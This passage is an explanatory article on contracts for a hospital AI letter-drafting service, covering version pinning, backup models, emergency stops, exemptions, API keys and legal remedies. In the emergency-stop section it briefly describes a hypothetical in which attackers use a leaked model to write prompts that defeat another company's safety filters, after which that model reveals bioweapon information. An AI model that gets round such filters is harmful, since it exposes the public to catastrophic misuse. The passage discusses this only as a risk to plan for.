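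$120,000 × 19 ÷ 365 ≈ $6,250

That is a modest sum, but a suspended customer would no longer owe money for a model it cannot use.

### Keeping the letters going

Version pinning lets a customer stay on one version of a model while newer ones appear. Bridge and colleagues propose a right to pin a version for 12 months from its general release, after which the supplier may discontinue it on 90 days' written notice. They suggest 24 months for uses that need extensive testing.

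The pinning period's starting date affects how long a hospital can use a version after approving it. If approval takes nine months, only three months of the period remain. The clause is unclear about whether the supplier can send its 90-day notice before those three months end. If the supplier can, the hospital gets three months of use instead of about six. The hospital should ask for the period to start when it approves the version, and for the notice to start only after the period ends.

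Pinning binds only the supplier, so the software firm should not promise a longer period than it has secured from the developer and the cloud provider. The proposed clause also has no exception for emergencies or legal orders, and a careful supplier would add one.

A substitute model can keep the service going when pinning fails. In a July 2026 commentary on Terms.Law, the California attorney Sergei Tokmakov recommends defining the service by its function. A supplier that promised a named model may owe nothing if that model becomes illegal to supply, whereas one that promised letter drafting to a stated standard has to find another way to provide it. Tokmakov would also require the supplier to substitute a comparable model, with notice and a minimum quality.

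The hospital should approve the backup in advance, using the same 3,000-letter test as for the main model, because an untested substitute could be worse for clinical letters than an outage. Testing two models costs more, and the hospital has to repeat the work when either one changes. A backup from another developer protects against more kinds of stop, since bankruptcy or a dispute with the hospital could remove all of one developer's models at once.

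Bridge and colleagues recommend escrow when the hospital runs the model on its own machines, so that a neutral company holds a copy of what the hospital would need if the supplier became insolvent. Their toolkit's contents page lists a section on business continuity and insolvency, but the body does not include it.

The hospital could also sign a short agreement with the developer. The developer would then send notices directly to the hospital, which would get the full 90 days' notice. If the software firm stopped paying its bills, the hospital could pay the developer to keep the model running for a while. In return, the hospital would describe how it uses the product and name someone the developer could call at any hour. A reviewer who already knew that a customer wrote clinical letters would be less likely to mistake them for misuse. Developers could not manage thousands of these agreements,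 so they would probably reserve them for customers whose failure could endanger life.

Hospitals also need to be able to end a contract during a long outage. The toolkit sets a target of 99.9% availability, which allows about 43 minutes of downtime in a 30-day month. If the product were down for 18 days, the hospital would get back only half its monthly fee, despite having had the product for 40% of the month. The supplier might also argue that a safety stop was emergency maintenance, which does not count as downtime. The toolkit's specific right to terminate after two months of poor performance applies to measures other than availability, such as accuracy. Tokmakov's proposal fills this gap by letting the customer leave with a refund after a set number of days without service, whatever the cause.

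### Do exceptions weaken an emergency stop?

A hospital might ask the developer to keep the model running for the hospital while shutting it off for everyone else. O'Brien and colleagues describe one hypothetical emergency in which this exemption is sensible and another in which it is not.

In the first scenario, people use AI agents to destabilise a small country's government and steal trade secrets. The developer restores a limit on how many prompts customers can send, but exempts pre-approved customers such as emergency services. In the second scenario, attackers use a leaked model to write prompts that defeat another company's filters, and that company's model begins to reveal how to make airborne rabies. The company considers leaving approved customers connected, but decides that the attackers could break into those customers' accounts, so it turns the model off for everyone.

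The objection is sound, and it gets stronger as more customers are exempted. If each exempt customer has an independent 1% chance of a break-in during the emergency, the chance that attackers get into at least one account is about 5% with five exempt customers and about 87% with 200.

A backup can avoid most of this conflict, because the hospital doesn't need that particular model to produce its letters. O'Brien and colleagues suggest returning customers to an earlier model, to software without AI or to human staff. An earlier model might have the same weakness, so the developer would have to test it first. They also point out that for some tasks, such as deciding whether to launch a nuclear weapon, limiting the role of AI from the start may be safer than relying on a backup.

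The example hospital might manage for a day without any model. If a doctor needs ten minutes to write a letter by hand, 4,000 letters would take about 667 hours. But if only 5% are urgent, for instance because they change a patient's medication, those 200 letters would take about 33 hours of staff time, and the rest could wait until the next day. The hospital would have to mark urgent letters in advance, which is easier than defending an exception during an emergency.

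Some services, such as ambulance dispatch, may have no safe way to wait. Their exception to the stop should cover one narrow task and work only from their own network, with a cap on requests and a person checking each result. It should expire after 24 hours unless the outside reviewer renews it. The developer should be able to cancel it immediately if attackers could reach the exempt accounts, if the law forbids the exception, or if the fault endangers the people the service serves.

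### Making a hosted stop work

The software firm can make narrow stops possible by giving each hospital its own API key, a password that identifies an application to the model's server. The cloud can then block one hospital's key and leave the other 39 running, whereas blocking a key shared by all 40 would cut them all off. The firm should keep the keys on its own servers, partly because OpenAI forbids customers to transfer API keys to third parties. Separate keys do not help if the developer suspends the firm's whole account, so the contract also has to require the narrowest effective stop.

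A key identifies the hospital but not the individual doctor making a request. O'Brien and colleagues note that paying users are easier to identify than people who use someone else's application. The hospital could check its own staff and attach a code to each request confirming that the person is eligible, for example by nationality, without revealing their name. The developer would have to trust the hospital's checks, and might not want to rely on thousands of such checks when facing an immediate legal order.

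A gateway, a program that every request passes through, can then apply the stop. Staff can use the software firm's gateway to block a doctor, a type of letter, a hospital or a model. The cloud provider needs its own gateway in case the firm is the wrongdoer. The firm also needs a list of every route to the model, including old model names and accounts with other cloud providers.

After a stop, each company should send a test request along every route and record that it failed. A failed request is better evidence that the stop worked than a message saying everyone received the notice. The firm should block the model without waiting for hospitals to confirm. If each of 40 hospitals independently has a 98% chance of confirming on time, the chance that all of them do is only about 45%.

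O'Brien and colleagues recommend training staff to follow the response plan. The organizations in the chain could rehearse a stop twice a year with a test account and time each step. Suppose the developer takes three hours, the cloud provider two, and the firm and hospital 15 between them. The stop takes 20 hours, which is within the 24-hour limit, but only because the developer and cloud provider were quick enough to make up for the firm and hospital exceeding their combined 12-hour allowance. A rehearsal should also include restoring the service, since restarting can fail too.

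Audits can check whether the companies keep these promises between rehearsals. Bridge and colleagues allow the customer one audit a year, and more after a security incident. That audit covers the supplier's security duties, so a hospital would have to extend it to the records of past stops, including how long each took and how many the supplier reversed on appeal. Suppliers strongly resist on-site audits. One auditor acting for all 40 hospitals would be less disruptive than 40 separate visits, and Bridge and colleagues mention joint audits as a common compromise.

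### What a court or arbitrator can repair

Suppose the developer wrongly suspends the software firm for 19 days. The firm has committed to pay the developer $200,000 a year and earns $4 million a year from its hospitals. It spends $150,000 on an emergency replacement, and its hospitals refuse to pay for the days they lost.

| Loss | Amount | Under Anthropic's terms | Under OpenAI's May 2025 terms |
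|---|---|---|---|
| Fees for the 19 days | About $10,400 | Possibly recoverable | Possibly recoverable |
| Emergency replacement | $150,000 | Excluded | Open to argument |
| Lost income from hospitals | About $208,000 | Excluded | Usually excluded |
| Most the firm could recover | | $200,000 | $200,000 |

The limit in the last row assumes that the firm paid the full $200,000 in the previous 12 months. Under Anthropic's terms, the firm would recover nothing unless it first showed that the suspension clause did not apply. OpenAI's exclusion and cap do not apply if the firm proves gross negligence or wilful misconduct, but an error by an automated system would rarely qualify.

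The hospitals may also claim against the firm. If each of the 40 lost $20,000 in staff time, their claims would total $800,000, but the firm could recover at most $200,000 from the developer. Terms.Law recommends matching the two sets of contracts, so that whatever excuses the developer also excuses the firm. That protects the firm but leaves the loss with the hospitals, which had the least control over the stop.

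A legally required stop can be even harder on the firm. OpenAI's terms excuse both sides for failures caused by government action, except for payment obligations. The firm would get no model and no damages, and might still owe its minimum commitment. It may be able to leave under another clause, which lets a customer terminate with 30 days' notice if an OpenAI update materially reduces what the service can do. The customer must decide within five business days of OpenAI's notice. It is unclear whether withdrawing a model counts as an update, or whether the firm would still owe the rest of its commitment after terminating.

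A court order to restore access would help the firm more than damages. Anthropic's terms don't rule this out, but courts usually require proof that damages would be inadequate. The firm could argue that the liability cap makes them inadequate. The hospital could argue urgent harm more persuasively, but it has no contract with Anthropic. OpenAI's terms would instead require the firm to use arbitration, preceded by informal talks that could last until 41 days after the suspension had ended.

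The outside reviewer in the clause set offers a faster remedy. The contracts could let the reviewer order the developer to restore access within two days, and require the developer to comply during any arbitration. They could also set a daily payment for any stop that lacked the required evidence or exceeded the permitted scope. A payment of about $11,000 a day would cover the firm's lost income.

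A developer could reasonably object that such payments would make it hesitate in a real emergency. The contract could exempt the first 48 hours of any stop made in good faith, when the facts are least certain. The developer would probably still charge more for accepting the risk, and a hospital that can write its urgent letters by hand might decide the protection is not worth the price.
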